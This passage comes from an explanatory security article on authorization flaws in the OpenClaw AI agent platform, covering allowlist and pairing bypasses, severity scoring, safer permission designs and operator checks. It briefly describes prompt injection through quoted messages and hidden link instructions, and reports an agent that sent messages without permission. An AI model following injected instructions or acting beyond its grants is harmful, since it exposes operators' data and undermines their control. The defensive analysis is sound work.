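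In the first attack, the recipient lost track of who had sent a message, as in the OpenClaw flaw that made a message from another session look like one from the user. In the third, permission to read one conversation also gave access to another. Slack acknowledged this problem, but the companies did not accept the other attacks as vulnerabilities because they regarded a workspace as a trusted environment. OpenClaw's maintainers make a similar assumption about people who share a gateway.

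AI agents change which software has to do the checking. In the USENIX research, the app was malicious, and Slack or Teams had to protect users from it. In most of the OpenClaw cases, the agent isn't malicious. The attacker is a person who messages it, and the agent's code has to stop that person.

A failed check can also expose much more in an agent than in Bitbucket's app, which offered a fixed set of actions. An agent with access to the command shell can attempt almost anything its account on the machine permits, and Carl can ask for it in ordinary language. Connecting many services to one agent also adds errors that an app for a single service would not have. A program that worked only with Telegram could have split identifiers at `|` without harm, but Nanobot applied the same rule to addresses from other services.

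## How serious are these flaws, and who decides?

Ben's access to Ana's agent in G is more serious the less she can trust him. OpenClaw's maintainers assume that she trusts everyone she lets interact with an agent that has tools. Their advisory on the BlueBubbles flaw, which GCVE reproduces, therefore calls it a "constrained authorization-consistency issue", meaning that two permission checks gave different results for Ben, but he gained no new power over Ana's machine.

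OpenClaw's maintainers add that the flaw is not a "multi-tenant boundary bypass". A multi-tenant service, such as webmail, has to protect its users from each other. The maintainers don't promise that protection to people who share a gateway.

### One trusted operator

The maintainers explain this assumption in OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (SECURITY.md), where they also state which reports they accept. They recommend one user per machine, with a separate machine or system account for each additional user. They expect everyone who can message an agent to share its tools, so they don't count it as a flaw if Ben uses any tool that isn't reserved for owners after he has been correctly accepted.

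A flaw that lets someone bypass an allowlist, authentication, an approval or a sandbox still counts as a vulnerability, so the maintainers fixed the pairing-store flaws and published advisories about them.

The maintainers wrote much of this down while they were receiving many reports. The policy of 8 February 2026 was short and had no section on the trust model, but OpenClaw had added one by 24 February. The timing suggests that the maintainers wanted fewer invalid reports, and they cite the volume of AI-generated findings as a reason for their strict requirements. They have since relaxed the assumption a little, and by September OpenClaw also supported "a mutually trusting team" on one gateway.

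Researchers now have to argue in these terms. GitLab reproduces a report about the missing `operator.admin` check on `/allowlist`, which includes a section on why the flaw is in scope. The reporter points out that the flaw doesn't depend on hostile operators sharing a gateway, and that similar commands already had the check. The maintainers often add a reminder of the trust model to their advisories. GitLab's *GHSA-vc32-h5mq-453v* (2026) includes this reminder for a flaw that let an approved non-owner attempt to edit another channel's allowlist. In a later advisory, which Corgea reproduces, the maintainers write that the practical impact depends on the operator's configuration and on whether less trusted input can reach the affected code.

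### People share these agents anyway

Many operators share the agent with others. Slack's documentation says that once someone installs the OpenClaw plugin, the agent is available to users in the workspace by default. OpenClaw's own lists can still block those users, but OpenClaw's *Security* mentions a few workspace channels where every member is trusted by default.

Under the heading "Shared Slack workspace: real risk", OpenClaw's maintainers warn that any accepted sender can get the agent to run commands, browse the web or use files, and may be able to extract any secrets it can reach. They consider a shared company agent acceptable only if its users trust each other and it is used strictly for business. They advise running it on a dedicated machine with its own accounts.

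Both sides agree that admitting the wrong person is dangerous, but they disagree about whether a failed group list does that. The maintainers have a good argument in the BlueBubbles case, because Ana had already given Ben access to the agent in private. But she had also restricted G to herself, using a setting the maintainers provide for that purpose. If the agent has more tools in G, Ben also gains access he never had in private.

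The security company CertiK takes a harsher view. Its *OpenClaw Security Report* counts more than 60 allowlist bypasses up to 18 March 2026 and describes such flaws as a way into everything the agent can execute. That is fair when a stranger takes an approved person's name, but it exaggerates what Ben gains from a pairing-store flaw. CertiK also considers careless deployment at least as risky as faulty code, since a gateway shared by people who don't trust each other is dangerous even without a bug. This supports the maintainers, because correct group lists wouldn't protect Ana from someone she should never have admitted.

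### Why the scores range from 3.1 to 8.8

The pairing-store flaws all began with the same mistake, yet their severity scores differ widely. On CVSS 3.1, the score for flaws like these is a sum of two parts:

`score = ease of attack + harm, rounded up to one decimal place`

Ease depends on how complicated the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether someone else has to act first. Harm depends on the expected damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each of which the scorer rates as none, low or high. CVSS 4.0 considers similar factors but doesn't use this sum, so the same flaw can score differently under the two versions.

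The table splits the published 3.1 scores into their parts. The parts are rounded, so a total can be 0.1 higher than they suggest.

| Flaw | Ease | Harm | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal groups | 1.2 | 2.5 (low confidentiality and integrity) | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| BlueBubbles groups | 2.8 | 1.4 (low integrity) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| iMessage groups | 2.8 | 3.6 (high integrity) | 6.5 | – |
| Group messages in general | 2.8 | 3.6 (high confidentiality) | 6.5 | 7.1 |
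| LINE groups | 2.8 | 4.2 (low confidentiality, high integrity) | 7.1 | – |
| Matrix room commands | 2.8 | 5.9 (high in all three) | 8.8 | 7.7 |

Apart from Signal, every flaw in the table is rated equally easy to exploit, so the scores differ because of the harm assumed. Those assumptions are hard to reconcile. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-26328* (2026) lists serious harm to integrity and none to confidentiality for iMessage, while Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-32027* lists the reverse for group messages in general. Both describe the same mistake, and their scores match only because CVSS weights both kinds of harm equally. For LINE, OSV's *GHSA-gp3q-wpq4-5c5h* (2026) adds some harm to confidentiality, which raises the same mistake to "high" severity.

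The Signal score is low partly because the scorer assumed a complicated attack that needs someone else's help, presumably Ana's approval of Ben's code. But she has to approve him in the other cases too, and the scores already reflect this because they are based on an attacker with some existing access. Tenable's *CVE-2026-31991* (2026) treats the Signal attack as simple and gives it 4.6.

Scorers also disagree about BlueBubbles. In GCVE's *CVE-2026-32006* (2026), VulnCheck and NIST, the US agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, assume the same harm but differ on complexity:

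`NIST, simple attack: 2.8 + 1.4 → 4.3`

`VulnCheck, complicated attack: 1.6 + 1.4 → 3.1`

VulnCheck's own CVSS 4.0 scores are just as uneven, so different scorers can't be the whole explanation. VulnCheck gives the BlueBubbles flaw 2.3, assuming a complicated attack that also needs special conditions on the target. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.26* gives the general flaw 7.1, assuming a simple attack and no special conditions, even though Ben needs an approved pairing code for both.

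The maintainers' wording may have contributed to this gap. They state in the BlueBubbles advisory that the flaw gives a person no power over the host beyond what that person already had in private chat. In the advisory on the general flaw, as Positive Technologies reproduces it, they state no such limit and call the problem an "authorization-policy boundary issue". Anyone who scored the flaws from these descriptions alone could easily have thought the general flaw was worse. The severity labels also differ, since VulnCheck marks the general flaw "medium" beside its score of 7.1 and Positive Technologies labels the same score "high".

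### Commands are worse than conversation

Part of the difference in severity between the BlueBubbles and Matrix flaws is real. Ben could send the agent messages and reactions in a BlueBubbles group, but the model might still refuse a strange request. On Matrix, he could give control commands, which can bypass the model.

In their advisory, which Miggo reproduces, the maintainers write that the severity of the Matrix flaw "remains high" because room commands can trigger privileged behaviour, depending on the operator's command and tool settings. CISA rates the technical impact as "total" for Matrix, according to OpenCVE (2026), and as "partial" for BlueBubbles.

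Still, a score of 8.8 assumes serious harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability all at once. In a default installation, the most powerful commands are off and some of the others need an owner. Ben could also give ordinary commands in private already. If he can only stop tasks, start new sessions and switch models in the room, low harm to integrity and availability seems more accurate, and the score falls to 5.4:

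`2.8 + 2.5 → 5.4`

The published score may still be right, because scorers are supposed to assume a reasonable worst case across many installations. An operator who has enabled powerful commands may be close to that worst case.

The operator of an installation can judge a flaw's severity better than any of these organisations, which can't see who is in the pairing store or what the agent may do in each group. If Ana's store contains only her own second phone, even the Matrix flaw hardly matters to her. But if it contains a contractor she barely knows and the agent can run shell commands in G, she should treat the "low" Signal flaw as urgent.

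### Has anyone used these flaws in an attack?

No real-world attack through these pairing-store flaws is documented. CISA recorded no exploitation of the iMessage, BlueBubbles or Matrix flaws, or of the Signal flaw, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-31991*. OpenCVE notes that the Matrix flaw is not in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. In April 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125072 Incorrect authorization in OpenClaw* listed no public exploit for the BlueBubbles flaw.

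Some of these checks came too early to show much. CISA assessed the BlueBubbles flaw on 20 March and the Matrix flaw on 7 May, each one day after its public record appeared.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. Its estimates for these flaws are tiny:

| Flaw | EPSS estimate |
|---|---|
| iMessage groups | 0.01% |
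| Group messages in general | 0.03% |
| BlueBubbles groups | 0.047% (20 April) |
| Signal groups | 0.026% (Tenable) or 0.15% (Exploit Intel) |
| Matrix room commands | Below 1% |

EPSS is better suited to flaws that criminals attack across the internet. Its model is trained on attacks that security companies detect, for example with network sensors, and those sensors are unlikely to detect Ben's messages to an agent in a private group. The agent's own records would show an ordinary message from someone it had accepted. Ben also doesn't need exploit code, so the absence of a public exploit is weak evidence about how easily he could use the flaw.

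But the low estimates may well be right. An attacker needs the operator's approval and membership in the right group, which rules out nearly everyone who attacks software for money. Accidental use seems more likely. Ben could ask the agent a question in G without knowing that Ana had meant to be the only one using the agent there, and neither would consider this an attack.

### Control panels on the open internet

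Press reports often illustrate OpenClaw's risks with the number of installations that anyone can find online. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 on 31 January 2026 by searching for web pages whose titles matched those of the agent's control panel. The security company SecurityScorecard later found 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Constantinescu (2026) reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that the count had passed 135,000 by 12 February.

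These figures don't measure growth reliably. Constantinescu treats the last figure as a sign of rapid expansion, but also says it jumped sharply from counts published earlier the same day. People can't have set up that many agents in a few hours, so most of the jump probably came from how researchers searched or counted. An installation can also appear more than once. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances had only 28,663 distinct internet addresses.

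More importantly, exposure to the internet is a different risk from a faulty group list. An exposed control panel lets a stranger connect to the gateway's web address and try to log in or exploit a flaw there. Ben never connects to that address, because his messages reach the agent through Telegram:

`exposed panel: stranger → gateway`

`group flaw: Ben → Telegram → adapter → gateway`

Ana's agent could therefore have the group flaw even if its control panel is reachable only from her own computer, as it is by default on an ordinary installation. An internet scan would not find her agent, and an exposed agent may not belong to any groups. The default is less safe for OpenClaw's container images, which accept connections from other machines unless the operator changes that setting.

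SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity. That is a reason to take exposed panels seriously, but it isn't evidence that anyone exploited a permission flaw in a group. The maintainers' security policy lists public internet exposure as out of scope, so they don't treat reports based on exposure alone as vulnerabilities.

### What users report

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, October 2026) gives a broader picture of the problems people describe. It draws on more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July. Two language models picked out 1,218 posts that might concern security, and human reviewers kept 162. The researchers also kept 180 of 358 GitHub issues with a security label.

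They then matched each report to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. One report could contain several, and the total came to 521:

| Category | Weaknesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% |
| Unsafe execution | 61 | 11.7% |
| Other categories | 93 | 17.9% |

The study's access category is much wider than failures between chats and groups. It also includes open gateways, weak passwords, permissive defaults and agents that exceed their instructions. One user complained that the agent had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. This fits the study's definition of an access problem, but it could have happened without anyone bypassing an allowlist.

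The 35.3% is a share of classified weaknesses, so it doesn't mean a third of users or installations had an access problem. Akhond and colleagues did not test whether anyone could exploit what the reports described. Some posts repeat warnings from elsewhere, such as one about more than 900 exposed gateways, rather than describe something that happened to the poster.

The study is good evidence that OpenClaw's users and developers worry about access more than any other kind of weakness. It is not a reliable guide to the pairing-store flaws, because people can report only what they notice, and an agent that wrongly answers Ben in G may seem to be working normally.

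## Which designs would prevent these failures?

In most of the flaws described so far, the code either lost part of a permission or never checked it. A safer agent would store each permission in full and check it at a point that no message, button or internal command can bypass. OpenClaw already has several parts of this design.

### Identifiers with a type

OpenClaw's lists contain mostly plain text, so an entry alone often doesn't show whether it refers to a person, a group or a display name. A safer check would give each identifier a type:

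```
Person(channel, id)
Conversation(channel, id)
Program(id)
```

Ben becomes `Person(telegram, 123456789)`, and a dashboard connected to the gateway becomes a `Program`. A `Person` never equals a conversation, even if both contain the same text. None of the types includes a display name, so the agent can show names on screen but can't compare them with a permission.

The adapter creates a `Person` only from a field that the messaging service has verified. If no such field exists, as with ZeptoClaw's webhook, the adapter has to leave the sender empty.

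In TypeScript, each type would need a distinguishing tag, because the compiler treats two types with the same fields as interchangeable. The compiler also can't check settings that Ana writes in a file, so the code that loads them must require entries such as `person:123456789` and reject any entry of the wrong type.

If Ana now enters G in `commands.allowFrom`, she gets an error instead of letting 40 people run commands. She can still let everyone in G run them, but she has to write something like `everyone-in:G`.

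### Grants that keep their scope

Each approval becomes a record with all five values:

```
Grant(sender, channel, account, conversation, actions)
```

Ana's settings from the opening example become three grants, all for her one Telegram account:

| Grant | Sender | Conversation | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Her direct messages | Requests, all commands |
| 2 | Ana | G | Requests, all commands |
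| 3 | Ben | His direct messages | Requests, ordinary commands |

Approving Ben's code creates only grant 3. That grant covers just his direct messages, so he couldn't use the agent in G even if a programmer merged all the grants into one list.

Access checks also have to treat the target as part of the action, so that permission to `read(G)` doesn't cover `read(management room)`. This would have prevented the flaw on Teams and three other channels.

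### One decision function

```
function allow(sender, channel, account, conversation, action):
    if any value is missing or has the wrong type:
        return no
    for each current grant:
        if this grant covers all five values:
            return yes
    return no
```

The function returns "no" unless it finds a grant, so an empty list can't open a group. Ana's half-configured Google Chat group would stay closed until she named someone.

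The function compares values without parsing them. Nanobot's shared code split every address at `|` because that was safe on Telegram. In this design, each adapter handles its own service's conventions before calling the function.

OpenClaw follows similar rules for connections to its gateway. According to OpenClaw, the gateway refuses any method that has no assigned permission, and a person with an unknown role gets no access. A role can only reduce the permissions a connection already has.

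The chat channels are moving towards shared code too. An earlier version of OpenClaw's access groups page listed six channels that used the shared sender check, and the October 2026 version lists 19. Matrix is on neither list. That may be a documentation oversight, but the maintainers should check it, given the flaw in April.

### A check before each action

If every handler has to call `allow` itself, a programmer will eventually forget one. Complete mediation is easier to achieve if the call sits inside the only function that can carry anything out:

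```
function perform(origin, action):
    if allow(origin.sender, origin.channel, origin.account,
             origin.conversation, action) = yes:
        carry out the action
    else:
        stop the task
```

The `origin` records who made the request and where. The adapter creates it when an event arrives, and later code passes it on unchanged. Starting a task, adding a reaction to a session and saving an incoming photo all count as actions. When a dashboard sends `/config` as a chat message, the dashboard remains the origin, so the command can't run with the gateway's greater permissions.

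The function reads the current grants each time the agent acts. If Ana deletes Ben's grant while the agent is working for him, the task stops at its next action, as the Trail of Bits audit recommended. But a single shell command can run for an hour, so deleting the grant should also cancel any command already running for him. Deleting the grant can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

The agent must then carry out exactly the action that passed the check. OpenClaw does this for shell commands that need approval. It ties the approval to the command, the working folder, the environment and the contents of the files involved, and refuses to run the command if any of them has changed. If it can't identify these precisely, it doesn't issue the approval.

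### Ana and Ben under the new check

The table runs the original example and several of the flaws through the function. Carl is still a stranger whom Ana has never approved.

| Event | Closest grant | What doesn't match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asks for a translation in private | 3 | – | Allowed |
| Ben asks for the same translation in G | 3 | Conversation | Refused |
| Ben sends `/config` in private | 3 | Action | Refused |
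| Ben presses a settings button in G | 2 | Sender | Refused |
| Carl changes his display name to Ben's and writes privately | 3 | Sender | Refused, and Carl gets a pairing code |
| Ben's task tries to open a file after Ana has deleted grant 3 | None | – | Refused, and the task stops |
| Ana asks in G for her next medical appointment | 2 | – | Allowed |

The last result is correct as far as the function is concerned, but 39 other people can read the answer. The check prevents many flaws and leaves some untouched:

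| Flaw | Component that stops it |
|---|---|
| Pairing approval counts in groups | Full scope in each grant |
| Approval on one account counts on another | Full scope in each grant |
| A group's identifier gives every member commands | Typed identifiers |
| A display name matches someone else's ID | Typed identifiers |
| An empty sender list opens a group | Refusal when a value is missing |
| A button or slash command skips the check | One function for all events |
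| A dashboard changes settings through a chat message | Original sender passed along with the request |
| A request reads an excluded room | Target included in the action |
| A task continues after the operator withdraws access | Fresh check before each action |
| The operator saves the wrong person's ID | None |
| The agent posts private information in a group | None |
| Someone else's text manipulates the model | None |

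To protect Ana's appointment, the agent needs a separate check on who can read the answer, such as Kolhe's rule of common rights. Anthropic uses a partial version for the memory of Claude Tag, its agent for shared workspaces. According to Anthropic, the agent keeps separate notes for each room. In a private room, it can also read notes it saved from public rooms, but it writes only to the private room's notes. What people say there therefore stays out of the notes that the whole workspace can read. But a rule about memory doesn't cover a document the agent opens for the first time.

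Checking the origin of each action does not stop manipulation, because the origin is genuine. Suppose Ana quotes a message from Ben that contains an instruction, and the model follows it. Every resulting action has Ana as its sender and passes the check. The platform can only limit the damage, for example by giving the agent fewer tools in G. OpenClaw offers read-only sessions in which the model never receives the tools for changing files.

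### Rules that outlast a patch

A test written for the iMessage patch covers iMessage. A rule about behaviour can also cover adapters that nobody has written yet. The most useful one for OpenClaw would be that adding a person to the pairing store must never change any group decision:

```
for each adapter:
    for each kind of event it accepts:
        for each test configuration:
            before = decision on Ben's event in G
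            add Ben to the pairing store
            after = decision on the same event in G
            require before = after
            remove Ben from the pairing store
```

The test should feed each adapter an event in the form the messaging service sends and check whether the agent acts. The Matrix flaw was in the adapter's own code, so a test that called the shared function directly would have missed it, though such a test would be easier. The events must include control commands and button presses as well as ordinary messages.

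The test should take its list of adapters from the program's own registry, so that it automatically includes any new messaging service and fails until the programmer supplies sample events for it. With 20 adapters, five kinds of event and 12 configurations, the test would make 1,200 comparisons. These run quickly because none needs a language model or a real messaging account.

If `groupPolicy` is `open`, Ben can use the agent in G both before and after pairing, so the test can't show whether pairing gave him access. The test needs configurations in which he starts without access to the agent in G, including one where `groupAllowFrom` is empty, because that was when the first pairing approval enabled the agent in groups. It must also confirm that Ana can use the agent in G and that pairing lets Ben use it in private, because an adapter that refused everyone would otherwise pass.

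The test should also name an owner beforehand, because otherwise approving Ben could make him an owner and change what he may do in groups. That behaviour is documented, but the maintainers might want to reconsider it if it kept making the test fail.

Other rules would cover the remaining classes of flaw:

- Changing a display name never changes a decision.
- An approval on one account never changes a decision on another.
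- A request gets the same decision whether it arrives as text, a slash command or a button press.
- Deleting an entry from an allowlist never gives anyone more access.
- Once the operator deletes a grant, no task that depends on it performs another action.

OpenClaw would fail the rule about deleted entries, because it still treats some empty allowlists as permission to give commands. The maintainers could keep that behaviour as a named exception in the test, so that anyone who later relied on an empty list would at least see that the behaviour was unusual.

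Some tools for such tests exist. OpenClaw gives plugin authors a function that reports which access groups a setting refers to, which of them matched the sender, and which were missing or failed. A test can use this function to confirm that the agent refused Ben because he wasn't on the list, not because someone misspelled the group's name.

OpenClaw also has mathematical models of its riskiest permission and isolation paths, written in the specification language TLA+. A computer explores each model's possible states, up to a limit, and looks for one that breaks a rule. This can find mistakes in the design, but it doesn't verify the TypeScript code, according to OpenClaw's documentation. A model of the rule "pairing counts only in direct messages" would probably have passed in April, even though the Matrix adapter was breaking that rule.

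### What the safer check costs

Exact permissions are harder to manage than broad ones. Ten people, three rooms and two accounts make 60 combinations, and Ana must also decide which commands each person may give. She could easily lose track and start approving everything.

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM (2026) found this problem when they reviewed OpenClaw's code from February 2026. OpenClaw's rules apply at four levels (global, agent, session and tool), with complicated precedence between them. The researchers warn that operators may weaken the protections or write a rule that doesn't do what they meant. An automated audit can easily miss such an error because the rule is valid.

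The same study still recommends finer control, in which access depends on the user, the sensitivity of the data, the tool and the situation. These two positions are compatible if the program stores detailed grants but lets Ana work with simpler ones. For instance, she could define an access group once and use it in several rooms. She would also need a way to look up everyone who is allowed to use the agent in G, and why, because mistakes are easy to miss when reading the settings level by level.

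If the agent asks Ana to approve every important action, she may stop checking the requests carefully. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that people paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. Even a careful person can miss hidden instructions. In a test of an assistant that fixes software bugs, Eykholt and colleagues put instructions in a link with no visible text, so the person who approved the work couldn't see what the model would read. Prompts are more useful when they are rare and show exactly what the agent will do.

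Another drawback is that many old settings lack information the new grants need, such as the account in old pairing approvals. If the program guessed, it might preserve the old flaw, but refusing the settings would lock people out. It could reasonably convert only the values it can establish and give Ana a list of the rest to confirm. Names need the same treatment, since the Telegram migration tool can turn an outdated username into the wrong person's number.

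Operators will still prefer names to numbers, so the control panel could show Ben's current name beside his saved ID and warn Ana if the name changes. For groups, the agent could copy the method that works for pairing. Ben would write in G, Ana would approve him there, and the agent would take both identifiers from his message. Ana would then have little reason to type a name.

Refusing when a value is missing will sometimes block legitimate work, for example when Discord can't confirm that someone belongs to a room. An agent that loses permission halfway through a task should be able to undo or safely end what it started. The interruptions and extra work are worth accepting for an agent with shell access, but the simpler lists are probably enough for one that only translates messages among friends.

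### A separate agent for each trust group

Ana could do without many of these rules by running one agent for herself and another for G. If the group's agent has no access to her mail or medical calendar, it can't expose them through a faulty check, a manipulated model or an answer posted in the wrong room.

OpenClaw's maintainers recommend separate gateways for people who don't trust each other. An experimental command, `openclaw fleet`, runs a gateway for each person or organisation in a container with its own stored data, credentials and network. Operators who need stronger isolation can add layers between the container and the machine, or use separate machines.

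The United Nations University similarly gives each of its users an isolated OpenClaw workspace and a separate browser. Users can add personal keys for AI models and messaging services. The university had to build the sign-in layer itself.

Separating users protects their data only if the platform enforces the separation. In their second penetration test, on a company's platform for building agents, Eykholt and colleagues found that data stayed in storage after a container finished its work, so one user could have reached files from another user's earlier session. The containers also had unrestricted access to the internet and held internal certificates. Giving Ben his own container on such a platform would have protected Ana less than she expected.

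The larger drawback is that trust groups overlap. Ana may share travel plans with Ben, family matters with Carl and work with both. Among *n* people there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, counting each person alone, or seven for these three and 1,023 for ten. Nobody would run that many agents, so Ana would have to combine some groups and accept that their members share access. Her work agent also couldn't check her private calendar before accepting a meeting.

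Each agent still needs the sender check. Separating the agents limits what Carl can reach, but if he gets past the group agent's allowlist, he can use everything that agent has. I would start with a few agents, divided by what they can access, and use exact grants within each.

Anthropic's Claude Tag combines the two approaches. It keeps separate notes for each room, and when a member with a connected Claude account messages it privately, it works under that member's own account.

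### How OpenAI runs persistent agents

OpenAI lists five safeguards for running persistent agents like OpenClaw: trusted control-plane services, sandboxing through its coding agent Codex, auto-review, agent identity and observability. A control plane is the part of a system that manages the agents, and observability means staff can follow what the agents do. If each agent has its own identity, staff can give it its own permissions and distinguish its actions from a person's.

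*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a second agent approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, 720 needed review and the reviewer rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

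Having a model review actions reduces the number of prompts, but it doesn't replace a permission check. A reviewer can recognise that deleting a folder is dangerous, but it can't tell from a request to translate a letter that Ana approved Ben only for private chat. It would need to see the grant, and code can check a request against the grant more reliably than a model can. According to OpenClaw, operators who use Codex can choose to turn on reviewed approvals, including auto-review where the set-up supports it.

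### What an operator can check today

OpenClaw's current tools and documentation let Ana check much of this herself:

- **The version.** Version 2026.8.1 or later includes the OpenClaw fixes described above.
- **The settings.** `openclaw doctor` catches many invalid combinations of lists and policies, and she should run it after every change to access settings. `openclaw security audit` reports risky settings under fixed check numbers, so she can set up an alert for them.
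- **The sandbox.** Sandboxing is off by default. `openclaw sandbox explain` shows where commands will actually run. If she blocks the tool for writing files but allows shell commands, the agent can still change files through the shell.
- **The group policy.** Each channel should have `groupPolicy` set to `allowlist` unless she trusts everyone in its groups. A channel without its own value takes the one in `channels.defaults.groupPolicy`, according to OpenClaw's documentation for version 2026.5.7.
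- **Old approvals.** The same documentation lists people in the pairing store as accepted under `dmPolicy: "allowlist"`. Switching from `pairing` to `allowlist` may therefore not remove Ben, so she should also review the saved approvals for each account.
- **The entries.** She should replace any remaining display names with user IDs and check the spelling of access-group names.

These tools can't detect a valid rule that Ana didn't intend, so she should also test the agent with a spare account. After confirming that she is registered as the owner, she can approve the spare account for private chat and add it to G, but not to `groupAllowFrom`. She should then use the spare account in G to mention the agent, send `/status` and press one of the agent's buttons. The agent should ignore all three while still answering Ana in G. Finally, she can delete the approval and send the agent a private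 message from the spare account. With `dmPolicy` set to `pairing`, the only reply should be a new pairing code.
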